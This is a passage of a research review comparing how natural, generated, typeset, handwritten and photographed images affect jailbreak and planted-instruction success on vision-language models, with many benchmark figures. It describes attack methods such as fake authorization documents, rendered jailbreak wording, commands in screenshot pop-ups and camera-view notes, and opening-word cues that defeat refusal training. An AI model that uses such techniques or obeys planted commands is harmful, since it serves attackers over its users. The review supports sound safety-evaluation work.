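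The 4.1-point gap between COCO photographs and harmful pictures in VISAFE-EVAL again confounds origin with meaning, because the photographs are natural and unrelated while the harmful pictures are generated and relevant. Li and colleagues obscure this in one passage by calling the harmful pictures "natural", although they took them from MM-SafetyBench or made them with Flux, an image generator.

### Relevant pictures from the web

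The preparatory work for HADES gives cleaner evidence about natural images. The final HADES set is synthetic, but its builders first tested pictures from Google. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024; not the group behind VISAFE-EVAL) had GPT-4 write 750 harmful instructions, each built around one keyword that a picture could show. They retrieved five pictures for each keyword and used CLIP to choose the best match. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the same instructions with no image, with a blank image and with the chosen picture.

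| Model | Text only | Blank image | Relevant web picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA version) | 26.7 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The web pictures increased harmful answers over the blank image on all six models, by 10.0 points on average. The blank image had already added 17.8 points over text alone. Comparing the web pictures only with text alone would therefore have made the effect of their content look almost three times as large as it was.

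Gemini's text-only figure needs some caution because the vision model may have handled messages without an image badly. The figure was zero in all five categories of harm, although the related text-only model gave some harmful answers in each.

These pictures differ from a blank canvas in more than relevance, and Li and colleagues did not test unrelated photographs. However, Zhang and colleagues found that an unrelated photograph usually has about the same effect as a blank canvas. If that also holds for these older models, most of the 10 points come from what the pictures show.

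### MMJailBench and its five kinds of meaning

*MMJailBench* varies the picture's meaning most systematically. It combines each of 272 harmful intents with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, and tests 16 models on the resulting 16,320 items. GPT-5 rates the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success.

They also ran the test without an image and with three kinds of picture unrelated to the request. The table describes how they made each kind.

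| Image | Source | Attack success rate (%) | Change from no image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization document | FLUX.2 | 47.7 | +13.0 |
| Identity credential | FLUX.2 | 45.2 | +10.5 |
| Work scene for the task | Z-Image Turbo | 44.9 | +10.1 |
| Person in a professional role | Z-Image Turbo | 43.6 | +8.8 |
| Dangerous context | Z-Image Turbo | 43.2 | +8.5 |
| Blank | Plain canvas | 37.0 | +2.2 |
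| Noise | Random pixels | 35.5 | +0.8 |
| Nature | Not stated | 35.5 | +0.7 |
| None | – | 34.8 | 0 |

FLUX.2 and Z-Image Turbo are both image generators, so all five meaningful kinds of picture are synthetic. This makes comparing them more useful for studying meaning, because a difference between two of them can't come from one being natural. But the results can't show whether a photograph of a real permit or identity card would have the same effect.

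The comparison with nature pictures is harder to interpret. If these are photographs, the gap of 7.7 to 12.2 points between them and the meaningful pictures reflects differences in both origin and meaning, as in VISAFE-EVAL. If they are generated, the gap comes from meaning alone. Either way, the low rates for blank images and noise are evidence that meaning matters, because they show that adding an image has little average effect on these models by itself.

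Authorization documents' lead over dangerous contexts is less certain than the table suggests. It is 4.5 points in the table, but only 1.5 points when averaged from the per-model rates that the builders also publish. In those rates, authorization documents did best on eight of the 16 models and dangerous contexts on four. The documents also contain readable words and come from a different generator than the dangerous scenes, so apparent authority may not fully explain their lead.

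Liu and colleagues, who built NatureMMJail, give separate evidence that signs of authority matter. They placed web pictures and reworded requests in pages styled like journals and newspapers, then removed the logos and rendered the pages again. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 74.0 to 53.7 percent for pages styled like the journal *Nature*, and from 41.6 to 26.6 percent for pages styled like *The New York Times*. They used an image editor for both versions, so removing the logos changed part of the pages' meaning but not their origin.

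All these effects are much smaller than the effect of wording. In MMJailBench, rewording a request, for instance from a mock system message to a story, changed the average success rate by more than 40 points, while changing the kind of meaningful picture never changed any single model's rate by more than 11.3 points.

### Typed and rendered instructions

MMJailBench also delivers every instruction in two ways, as typed text and as text rendered inside the image. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7 percent of the time and rendered ones 40.6 percent. Models misread or missed the task in 4.1 percent of the rendered items, but excluding those raises the success rate for rendered instructions only to 42.3 percent. Both versions include one of the five meaningful pictures, so the typed version isn't a text-only test.

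The gap between the two versions varied widely by model. It was 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, but under 1 point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The builders publish the size of each gap but not its direction. The three largest must all favour typed text, because the overall average couldn't otherwise reach 10.1 points. For the other 13 models, the average advantage of typed text is only about 3.3 points.

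This seems to contradict MM-SafetyBench, where printing the key phrase in an image made LLaVA-1.5 far more likely to give a harmful answer, but the two benchmarks use different typed baselines. MM-SafetyBench used a plain question, while every typed instruction in MMJailBench already has jailbreak wording around it. Rendering the instruction as an image moves that wording into the image too, where it may be less persuasive.

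Newer models also seem better at refusing printed words. In another part of VISAFE-EVAL, Li and colleagues kept the typed message neutral and put the harmful subject entirely in the image. The ten models refused 65.3 percent of the time on average when a generated picture showed the subject, and 87.5 percent when the image stated it in words. Both images are synthetic and express the same intent, so this 22-point difference comes from how the image conveys its meaning. Some of the difference may come from pictures that were too vague to refuse.

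### Clearer generated pictures

If meaning matters, a generated picture that shows its subject clearly should draw more harmful answers than one that shows it poorly. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeBench*, tested this with 500 harmful requests. (This is the later of the two sets with that name.) They kept the text fixed and used six kinds of image:

- solid black;
- solid white;
- random coloured noise;
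- a picture that didn't match the request, such as a medical image with a question about physical harm;
- a picture that Stable Diffusion 3 made from the request's keywords;
- SafeBench's own picture, also from Stable Diffusion 3.

For SafeBench's own pictures, a language model wrote a detailed description of a scene that fit the request. Stable Diffusion drew the scene, and a VLM checked whether its meaning matched the request. If it didn't, the VLM suggested changes and Stable Diffusion redrew it.

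Ying and colleagues report that their own pictures drew more harmful answers than the other five kinds. They show the comparison only in a chart, but give attack success rates for their own pictures on four models: 43.1 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B, 31.7 for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, 25.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 15.0 for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B. The effect of images without a relevant meaning varied by model. Among these images, black ones had the highest success rate on CogVLM and the lowest on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a blank image can push models in either direction.

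The comparison between the last two kinds is the most informative, because the same generator made both and they differ only in the care taken over the content. It suggests that tests with keyword pictures understate the effect a relevant picture can have. However, the refined pictures may be more menacing as well as clearer, because the instructions were to describe the subject as a criminal suspect would picture it.

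*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) offers similar evidence. It introduces MM-SafetyBench++, whose pictures come from the newer generator Qwen-Image and match their descriptions better by automatic measures. Attacks succeeded 41.0 percent of the time on this set, compared with 22.7 percent on the original MM-SafetyBench. Both sets use generated pictures, so synthetic origin can't explain the rise. But some of the rise could come from the requests, if those also changed.

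### The comparison that is still missing

The next table sorts the studies into the two-by-two design. It leaves out blank and noise images, and comparisons between two versions of a generated picture.

| Study | Natural, relevant | Natural, unrelated | Generated, relevant | Generated, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench's first experiment | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Li and colleagues (HADES preparation) | Yes | – | – | – |
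| Luo and colleagues (JailBreakV-28K) | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Li and colleagues (VISAFE-EVAL) | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – |
| MemeSafetyBench | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| Liu and colleagues (NatureMMJail) | Yes | – | Yes, with different text | – |
| *MMJailBench* | – | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Ying and colleagues (SafeBench) | – | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

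No study has compared synthetic and natural images that are both relevant to the request while keeping the text the same. NatureMMJail changed the text as well as the origin of the images, and MemeSafetyBench paired its generated images with requests at random, so they matched poorly.

The column for unrelated generated pictures is the least certain. Ying and colleagues' mismatched pictures may belong there, because their example could be an image from another category of their own set. The nature pictures in MMJailBench may also belong there. If neither does, nobody has tested a generated picture that is clearly unrelated to the request.

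No published jailbreak test appears to keep the request and the picture's subject fixed while changing only whether the picture is a photograph or AI-generated. The redrawn web pictures in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* differ from the originals in style as well as origin. Outside jailbreaking, the SCAM dataset pairs photographs of handwritten words with versions in which the words are typeset, but it tests object recognition.

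The existing results show that an image's meaning has an effect on its own, but they don't establish how much of the difference between natural and generated images comes from meaning. Relevant web pictures outperformed blank images by 10.0 points in the HADES preparation, and relevant generated pictures outperformed them by 8.0 points in MMJailBench. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found a similar drop of 12 points with unrelated images.

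The 2-point difference between the 10.0 and 8.0 figures can't be attributed to origin, because the two figures come from different models, requests and judges. In JailBreakV-28K, relevant generated pictures beat blank ones by only 0.3 points, so results for generated pictures alone vary between studies by far more than 2 points. An origin effect of several points in either direction is consistent with everything published so far.

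## Does typeset text stand in for text in photographs, screenshots and documents?

The SCAM dataset of handwritten and typeset notes comes closer to a matched comparison for text than anything researchers have done for pictures. But it tests only one of the ways that text in an image can affect a model.

### Words that mislead and words that ask

If someone puts a note reading "taxi" next to a clock, a model may identify the picture as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It works when the written word affects the model's output more than the object does, and it produces a wrong answer to a harmless question.

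Text in an image can also be a request or a command. In a jailbreak test such as FigStep, it is a harmful request, which a safe model refuses. Planted instructions, also known as indirect prompt injections, are commands that someone other than the user has written into a web page, document or physical scene. A safe model ignores even harmless ones, because they didn't come from the user.

All of these attacks fail if the model can't read the words. They otherwise test different behaviour, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

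### What changes outside a clean typeset image

Text in real images differs from clean type in legibility, perspective, surrounding layout and apparent source.

Photographing text mainly affects its legibility and perspective. For *MDPBench* (2026), a test of how well models read documents, researchers photographed printed pages and computer screens indoors and outdoors. The images show glare, shadows, creased paper, slanted lines and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) covers warped paper, photographed screens, uneven light and tilt as separate conditions. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) lists defects from other sources: banding and lost resolution in flatbed scans, yellowed paper and ink showing through in old documents, and speckles and uneven toner in repeated photocopies.

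These defects can cause many reading errors. *DocPTBench* (2025) compares digital documents with photographs of them. From digital documents to photographs, the overall error score of MinerU2.5, a document-reading model, rose from 11.1 to 37.3 on one group of documents and from 17.4 to 47.4 on another. In a jailbreak test, a model that couldn't read a photographed request because of such errors would look safe, as PALO did with the Bengali and Hindi images.

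Different models also have trouble with different images. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) tested 17 models on documents captured under varied conditions, and models with similar overall accuracy often failed in very different ways. A test builder therefore can't assume that a photograph one model reads easily will be easy for another.

Screenshots are usually as sharp as typeset images because no camera is involved. But their words appear among menus, adverts and other people's messages, so the model has to work out which ones matter. A screenshot also suggests where the words came from, such as a bank's website or a colleague's email, whereas a phrase on a blank background has no apparent source. The success of authorization documents in *MMJailBench* suggests that an apparent source can matter for jailbreaks.

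### How SCAM compares handwriting with a digital font

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. Nine people took the photographs with nine different phones, in places such as homes, shops and streets. The set includes 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases.

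The researchers then made two edited versions of every photograph. In NoSCAM, they covered the writing with the note's colour. In SynthSCAM, they put the same words back in the Roboto font and the original ink colour. The object, background, lighting and camera are the same in all three versions.

Each model had to choose between the object's name and the attack word on the note. For 99 CLIP-type models, which match images with text but don't write answers, the researchers checked which of the two was closer to the image's embedding. They asked 12 generative models (VLMs in the sense used here), including versions of LLaVA, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and Claude, a question with the two options.

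The handwritten words caused nearly all the errors. The generative models chose the object 97 to 99 percent of the time when the notes were blank, but with handwritten notes their accuracy ranged from 39.5 percent for a version of LLaVA to 96.8 percent for GPT-4o.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks closely match real ones and can reliably replace them in research. A later study of household robots, *Not What You Asked For* (2026), cites this as an established result. But the averages for CLIP-type models cast doubt on it, since handwritten notes lowered their accuracy by about 26 points and digital notes by about 36.

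### Similar averages on different images

Westerhoff and colleagues also counted how often the two attacks succeeded on the same image. The table shows the average number of images per model. The CLIP column covers only models with over 90 percent accuracy on the blank notes, and its total is one short because of rounding.

| Outcome | Generative models | CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Both notes misled the model | 201 | 341 |
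| Only the handwritten note did | 124 | 18 |
| Only the digital note did | 96 | 154 |
| Neither did | 741 | 648 |
| Total | 1,162 | 1,161 |

The rates for generative models follow from the first column:

```
handwritten success = (201 + 124) / 1162 = 28.0%
digital success     = (201 + 96)  / 1162 = 25.6%
disagreement        = (124 + 96)  / 1162 = 18.9%
```

The attacks had different outcomes on almost a fifth of the images, but their success rates differ by only 2.4 points because each attack succeeded on a similar number of images where the other failed. Of the 325 images on which the handwritten note misled the average model, the digital note failed on 124, or 38 percent. Someone who used the digital version to find and fix a model's errors could miss many of the errors that real notes cause.

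Based on the published accuracies, the two attacks would have disagreed on about 34 percent of images if their successes had been unrelated within each model. They actually disagreed on 18.9 percent, so the digital note helps predict which real notes will work. Some of the remaining disagreement could be random variation in the models' answers, which running the same photographs twice would reveal.

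For CLIP-type models, the handwritten note succeeded on 30.9 percent of images and the digital one on 42.6 percent. The disagreement is lower, at 14.8 percent, but nearly all of it comes from images where only the digital note succeeded. The digital note succeeded on 95 percent of the images where the handwritten one did, so a test using only digital notes would miss few of the failures that handwritten notes cause, but it would overstate their rate by more than a third.

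Among the 12 generative models, the handwritten note was more effective on eight and the digital note on four. The largest gap was on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which handwritten notes misled on 48.0 percent of images and digital notes on 35.2 percent. Digital notes misled GPT-4o more often than handwritten ones did, on 5.4 percent of images compared with 3.2 percent. Even so, the two versions rank the 12 models in nearly the same order, so the digital version is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them will fail.

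Results from an image encoder tested alone may not hold for the full model either. The encoder in the LLaVA models made more errors with digital notes than with handwritten ones, but the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 made slightly fewer with digital notes. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that had resisted handwritten notes much better when tested alone, but that model was no more robust.

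SCAM's digital words are still on a note in a photograph, so it mostly compares handwriting with one clean font. It doesn't test typeset images like those in MM-SafetyBench or FigStep. The words may also differ in size or legibility between the two versions. Size seems to matter, since the CLIP-type models' accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture.

Above all, SCAM measures misclassification, not harmful compliance. A model that calls a clock a taxi hasn't helped anyone do harm, and models aren't trained to refuse in such cases. SCAM is evidence that handwriting and type can affect a model differently, but it can't show whether a harmful request would succeed more or less often if it were handwritten instead of typeset.

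### Typeset requests in jailbreak tests

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how the appearance of clean type affects jailbreaks. They call the attack prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak, because the user sends a harmful request and GPT-4o judges whether the answer helps with it. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that already include jailbreak wording, and sent each one as typed text and as an image of black type on white at 12 font sizes. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For images, it gives the highest rate across all font sizes.

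| Model | Typed text | Typeset image, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

Typing the prompt worked much better than showing it as an image on GPT-4o and Claude, but made almost no difference on Qwen3-VL. Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Nearly a quarter contain strings that a computer had optimized to break text models, and on GPT-4o these succeeded 76.4 percent of the time as typed text and 4.9 percent as images. The strings don't explain the whole gap, because on the largest group, ready-made jailbreak prompts, the success rate against Claude still fell from 42.8 percent as typed text to 21.0 percent as images.

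Type that was too small to read easily had a low success rate, as one would expect. Once the text was legible, making it larger had little further effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues then asked whether embeddings could predict success. They used two embedding models to measure how far each typeset image was from the text it contained:

```
distance = || image vector / |image vector| − text vector / |text vector| ||
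```

A distance near zero would mean that the embedding model represents the image of the words almost the same way as the words themselves. Across font sizes, shorter distances correlated with higher success rates on all four models. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with the other embedding model.

These correlations depend heavily on the smallest font sizes. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages give JinaCLIP correlations of −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. Embedding distance therefore seems to separate text a model can barely read from text it can read. There is little evidence that it predicts which of two legible images, such as a clean page and a clear photograph, will be more effective.

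The researchers also altered the images digitally. Changes to colours and contrast had little effect, while heavy blurring reduced the success rate on every model, for example from 18.0 to 0.7 percent on Claude. Rotating the text roughly halved the rate on Claude and Mistral but hardly changed it on GPT-4o, where it was already only 6 percent. These figures don't support the paper's description of Claude as relatively stable under rotation. A tilted photograph could also make a request less effective on only some models, although digital rotation isn't the same as photographing a page at an angle.

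Small differences in these results may be noise, because the same unaltered images succeeded 48.2 percent of the time on Qwen3-VL in one part of the study and 43.4 percent in another. Balakrishnan and colleagues used only one style of type and warn that their results may not apply to other fonts or handwriting.

### An older finding that typeset attacks are stronger

In early 2025, typeset images still looked more dangerous. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested DeepSeek-VL2, an open VLM, with 750 typeset attacks and 750 attacks that used a picture's content. They drew both from MM-SafetyBench and the later SafeBench. The success rate of typeset attacks was 20.3 percentage points higher on average, and reached 40 percent for economic harm and 38 percent for fraud.

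The gap may partly reflect DeepSeek-VL2's trouble with pictures. The model often answered picture attacks with meaningless repeated words, which the judge counted as safe. Ying and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The result resembles the one for LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, but the newer models in VISAFE-EVAL refused printed words more often than pictures. Typeset images were once the strongest attack, but a test set that includes only typeset images for that reason may now be using the weaker kind of attack.

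All of these jailbreak results come from cleanly typeset text. No published jailbreak test appears to present the same request in all four forms: a typeset image, a photographed note, a real screenshot and a scan. Most of the evidence about text on pages and screens comes from studies of planted instructions.

### Planted instructions on document pages

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on documents and web content containing planted commands. It supplied the same content as text and as images of black type on white. Using images never made the commands more successful and usually made them much less successful. In one of the paper's two tests, the commands' success rate fell from 75.0 percent to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2 to 55.4 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

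The models could read the images. They followed a single harmless instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or shown as an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they followed the typed one at least twice as often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models mostly learn to obey typed instructions and to describe images.

Their explanation also helps reconcile the results for planted commands with those for jailbreaks. They treat refusing harmful requests and following instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker when the words are in an image. Putting text in an image can therefore help a harmful request get past a refusal, but it makes the model less likely to obey a planted command.

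This difference between text and images could shrink. Training three open models to follow harmless instructions in images raised the success rate of commands planted in images by 13 to 19 points. Agents that learn to work from screenshots may become more vulnerable in the same way.

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why commands in images fail. They planted commands in 191 documents and gave each document to six models as text and as page images. Some commands told the model to add a marker to its answer, and others told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. On Qwen3-VL-8B, switching from text to page images cut the success rate of the first kind from 73.8 to 5.0 percent but that of the second kind only from 98.7 to 78.0 percent, a difference that a single average would hide.

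Poor legibility doesn't explain most of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out 91 percent of the commands in images to add a marker, but followed only 38 percent. It followed all of them on the same pages when the user gave it permission to follow commands in the document. In another test, Liu and colleagues used software to transcribe Qwen's page images and gave Qwen the transcripts as text. Despite the transcription errors, Qwen followed 41.8 percent of the commands, compared with 1.1 percent when it saw the pages as images.

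Changing either the resolution or the type size could raise Qwen's success rate for the replacement command by more than 25 points. The command's position and wording also had a large effect. A result for one clean page layout may therefore not hold even for another.

An experiment on Qwen's internals may explain why layout matters. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the part of the input containing the command, commands given as text stopped working. The add-a-marker command, when shown in an image, still succeeded 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent without the block, and stopped working only when they blocked the whole page. The image encoder had apparently spread information about the command across the page. If other models work this way, the content around a command could affect how they process it, and tests that show a phrase on a blank background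 can't measure that effect.

Both studies used clean, software-rendered pages, so they provide little evidence about scans. Zhang and colleagues also note that their defence gives no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or scanned PDF.

### Planted instructions on screens and in camera views

Tests of computer-use agents use images closer to real screenshots. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built on copies of five online services. Its shopping and news pages were made from real screenshots, with added pop-ups containing commands, while the email and chat commands arrived as messages. The table shows how often, in percent, two agents working from screenshots completed the planted task.

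| Service | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4 | 31.7 |
| Booking.com | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| BBC News | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Messenger | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Email | 44.9 | 37.2 |

The study also tested browser agents, and some completed nearly every planted task on certain sites. Those agents could read the command in the page's code as well as on the screen, so their results don't isolate the effect of an image.

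Cao and colleagues suggest that commands failed more often on BBC News because pop-ups are unusual there and the user had only asked for a news summary. The user's task did matter in their email test, where a browser agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.7 percent of the time when asked to reply to emails, but only 16.7 percent when asked for a summary. Testing a typeset phrase on its own would miss these effects of apparent source and context. The models are now old, and the study didn't test the same commands as plain typeset text, so it can't show how far off such a test would have been.

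Robots and smart glasses may come across planted text in physical scenes. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses notes in a robot's camera view, with "Have a nice day!" as a control. The control shows whether the mere presence of writing disturbs the robot.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed printed commands with smart glasses and tested 12 models on more than 200 of the images. Distance had the largest effect of the conditions they compared. The models' average success rate fell from 26.6 percent at the nearest distance to 13.0 percent at the farthest. Dim light and an oblique view each lowered it by about three percentage points.

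They also ran a digital version, adding text below existing pictures, much like MM-SafetyBench's combined images. Their abstract gives maximum success rates of 96 percent for simulated scenes and 60 percent for real ones, which suggests that digital tests overstate the danger. However, their detailed results for the glasses include a 100 percent success rate for Qwen3-VL-235B on three of the six tasks. The digital and physical tests also used different scenes, so even correct maximums wouldn't isolate the effect of the camera.

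## When does the mismatch overstate a weakness, and when does it hide one?

A test can misjudge a model because it has the wrong mix of image types, or because the model reacts differently to the test's images of one type than it would to real images of that type. Reweighting the results can correct the mix if every type has been measured, but it can't correct an inaccurate rate for any one type.

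### The wrong mix of images

The average attack success rate (ASR) is the sum, over image types, of each type's share times its own rate:

```
average ASR = Σ share(type) × ASR(type)
```

The shares here are shares of harmful requests that come with an image, not of all traffic. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Image type | Share of test | Share in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
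| Typeset | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Generated | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Photograph | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Scanned document | 0% | 35% | 30% |

```
test = 0.50×40 + 0.50×20                       = 30.0%
use  = 0.10×40 + 0.05×20 + 0.50×10 + 0.35×30   = 20.5%
```

The test result is 30 percent regardless of how well attacks with documents work, because the test contains no documents. If those attacks succeed 30 percent of the time, the average success rate in use is 20.5 percent, and the test overstates the weakness by 9.5 points. If they succeed 70 percent of the time, the average rises to 34.5 percent, and the test understates the weakness by 4.5 points. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the image would send documents every time and succeed 70 percent of the time.

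The types in this test make up only 15 percent of the images in use and contribute 5 points to the average. The other 85 percent could contribute anything from 0 to 85 points, so going by this test alone, the true average could be anywhere from 5 to 90 percent.

The formula also assumes that each image type has the same rate in the test as in use. This assumption can be wrong even if the images are identical, because people may send different requests with different types of image. For example, photographs might often come with questions about drugs, and documents with questions about fraud.

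### Pictures that the model misreads

A model that misreads pictures can look safe because its answers are irrelevant, as IDEFICS did. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave irrelevant answers to unsafe requests from VLGuard, a safety dataset. The model gave harmful answers to 64.3 percent of the requests, gave irrelevant answers to 30.1 percent and refused 5.7 percent. About five sixths of its seemingly safe answers were therefore irrelevant, though misread pictures may not explain all of them.

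Misread pictures can hide a weakness or exaggerate it, depending on the judge. Some studies count every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. That rule would give an attack success rate of about 94 percent for the same answers, because it counts the irrelevant ones as harmful.

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that keyword rules and Llama Guard, a moderation model, agreed about as often as chance would predict. They also told three models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". This brought the measured attack success rate on FigStep close to zero. On a set of harmless questions, the measured refusal rate of Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three, rose to nearly 100 percent, although its accuracy fell only slightly.

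With a judge that reads the content, unclear test pictures probably hide some weakness. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) added noise to generated pictures at four strengths, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more harmful answers as the noise decreased. They also compared five generated pictures for each request, and the pictures that best matched the request had the highest attack success rates. In both experiments, the typed text contained the whole harmful request, so the model didn't need the picture to understand it. Clarity should matter even more when the picture replaces a key phrase, as in MM-SafetyBench. A later audit found that most of that benchmark's regenerated pictures were ambiguous.

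The test can overstate a weakness when the typed question is harmless and only the picture reveals the danger. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *VLSBench* this way. One item pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting "fast results with this equipment". If the model misses the syringes but would have given a warning about a clear photograph of them, the test makes the model look weaker than it is.

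Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with written captions on 200 items. The share of safe answers rose from 16.0 to 22.5 percent on Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17.0 to 11.5 percent on InternVL2.5-8B, so making the content explicit didn't reliably help. Qwen2-VL gave its highest share of safe answers, 29.5 percent, when it had neither picture nor caption, and most of those answers were refusals. The model was probably refusing because it couldn't see what the question was about, in which case the higher share doesn't show that it was safer.

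### Images outside safety training

A model may also read an image correctly but fail to apply what it learned from text-based safety training. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a gap between the model's internal representations of text alone and of text with an image.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same problem with VLGuard, which pairs each harmless image with both a harmful and a harmless request, so the images couldn't be what separated the two groups. The language models inside three versions of LLaVA clearly separated harmful from harmless requests when given text alone, but the representations of the two groups largely overlapped when images were added. However, Guo and colleagues averaged the representations over all text and image tokens, so the identical image tokens could have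 hidden a difference that remained in the text.

If this explanation is right, the error in a test depends on which images the developer's safety training covered. A test overstates the weakness if that training covered the test's images less well than the images people send. It hides the weakness if developers trained the model on typeset attacks but not on scanned forms or screenshots.

The coverage of safety training may have changed over time. Guo and colleagues tested six models on MM-SafetyBench. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks with generated images and attacks with typeset images both succeeded about 87 percent of the time. On the four newest models, from 2024, the success rate was 16 to 23 percentage points higher with generated images than with typeset ones. Safety training on typeset attacks could explain this, but so could an improved ability to read text in images, which would let a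 model recognize the harmful words. If the figures come from a keyword judge, some of the gap could also come from cases where the model misread the picture and the judge counted its response as a success.

### Models trained to refuse what a known test looks like

Training on examples that resemble a public test can teach a model to refuse requests based on the examples' surface features. The test then hides weaknesses that appear with other images, and the model may also refuse requests with harmless images that look similar.

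Fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep from 90.4 percent to zero. FigStep wasn't in the training data, but VLGuard also contains typeset images. When Guo and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to describe harmless VLGuard pictures, the models often refused. They also often refused harmless questions that came with no picture or a blank one, so the look of the images can't be the only cause. However, some of those questions made little sense without their original picture, which would have raised the refusal rate.

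Hu and colleagues compared safety training on text alone with safety training on text and images. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on FigStep's requests and on VLSBench, whose images are mostly generated pictures or existing photographs.

| Model | Safety training added | FigStep | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.6 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | 96.4 | 14.0 |
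| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text and images | 99.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 98.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text and images | 100.0 | 78.4 |

A defence that looks nearly perfect on FigStep can do badly elsewhere. But the table doesn't show that the image style is responsible, because the requests and the judge also change between the two sets. Text-only training, which included no typeset images, brought LLaVA to 96.4 percent on FigStep. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the typed query often reveals the harm, and in their example from FigStep the typed text repeats the request.

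Qwen2-VL's results are more encouraging for defenders because its training carried over to VLSBench much better. But VLSBench has only unsafe pairs, so we can't tell from the scores how much of Qwen2-VL's improvement comes from recognizing danger and how much from excessive caution.

Hu and colleagues also found that training on text and images worked better on MM-SafetyBench than text-only training. They attribute the difference to the phrase "the image shows", which appears in most of the benchmark's questions but not in the text-only training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewording the questions. If they are right, a model's score on MM-SafetyBench partly reflects whether it has learned to respond cautiously to questions phrased that way.

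Chen and colleagues tested a cue of this kind. In VLGuard's training data, certain opening words occur mostly in harmless requests and others mostly in harmful ones. A LLaVA model fine-tuned on this data gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of unsafe requests. When they changed the opening word and allowed three rewordings of each request, the figure rose to 55.0 percent. A similar change to harmless requests raised refusals from 4.5 to 91.8 percent. Hiding the opening word from the model also changed how likely it was to refuse, which is good evidence that the word itself acted as a cue.

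That study did not vary the style of its images, but the same process could apply to style. If black type on white appears almost only in harmful training examples, a model could learn to refuse any image in that style, regardless of its content. It would then refuse a harmless slide, but might not refuse harmful words in a photograph, even if it refused the same words in black type on white.

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which removes harmful knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. Under the same changes in wording, their best version gave harmful answers to 10.2 percent of unsafe requests and refused 7.6 percent of harmless ones. But about 94 percent of its answers to the original unsafe requests were irrelevant, which would make this successful defence hard to distinguish in a test from a failure to read the image.

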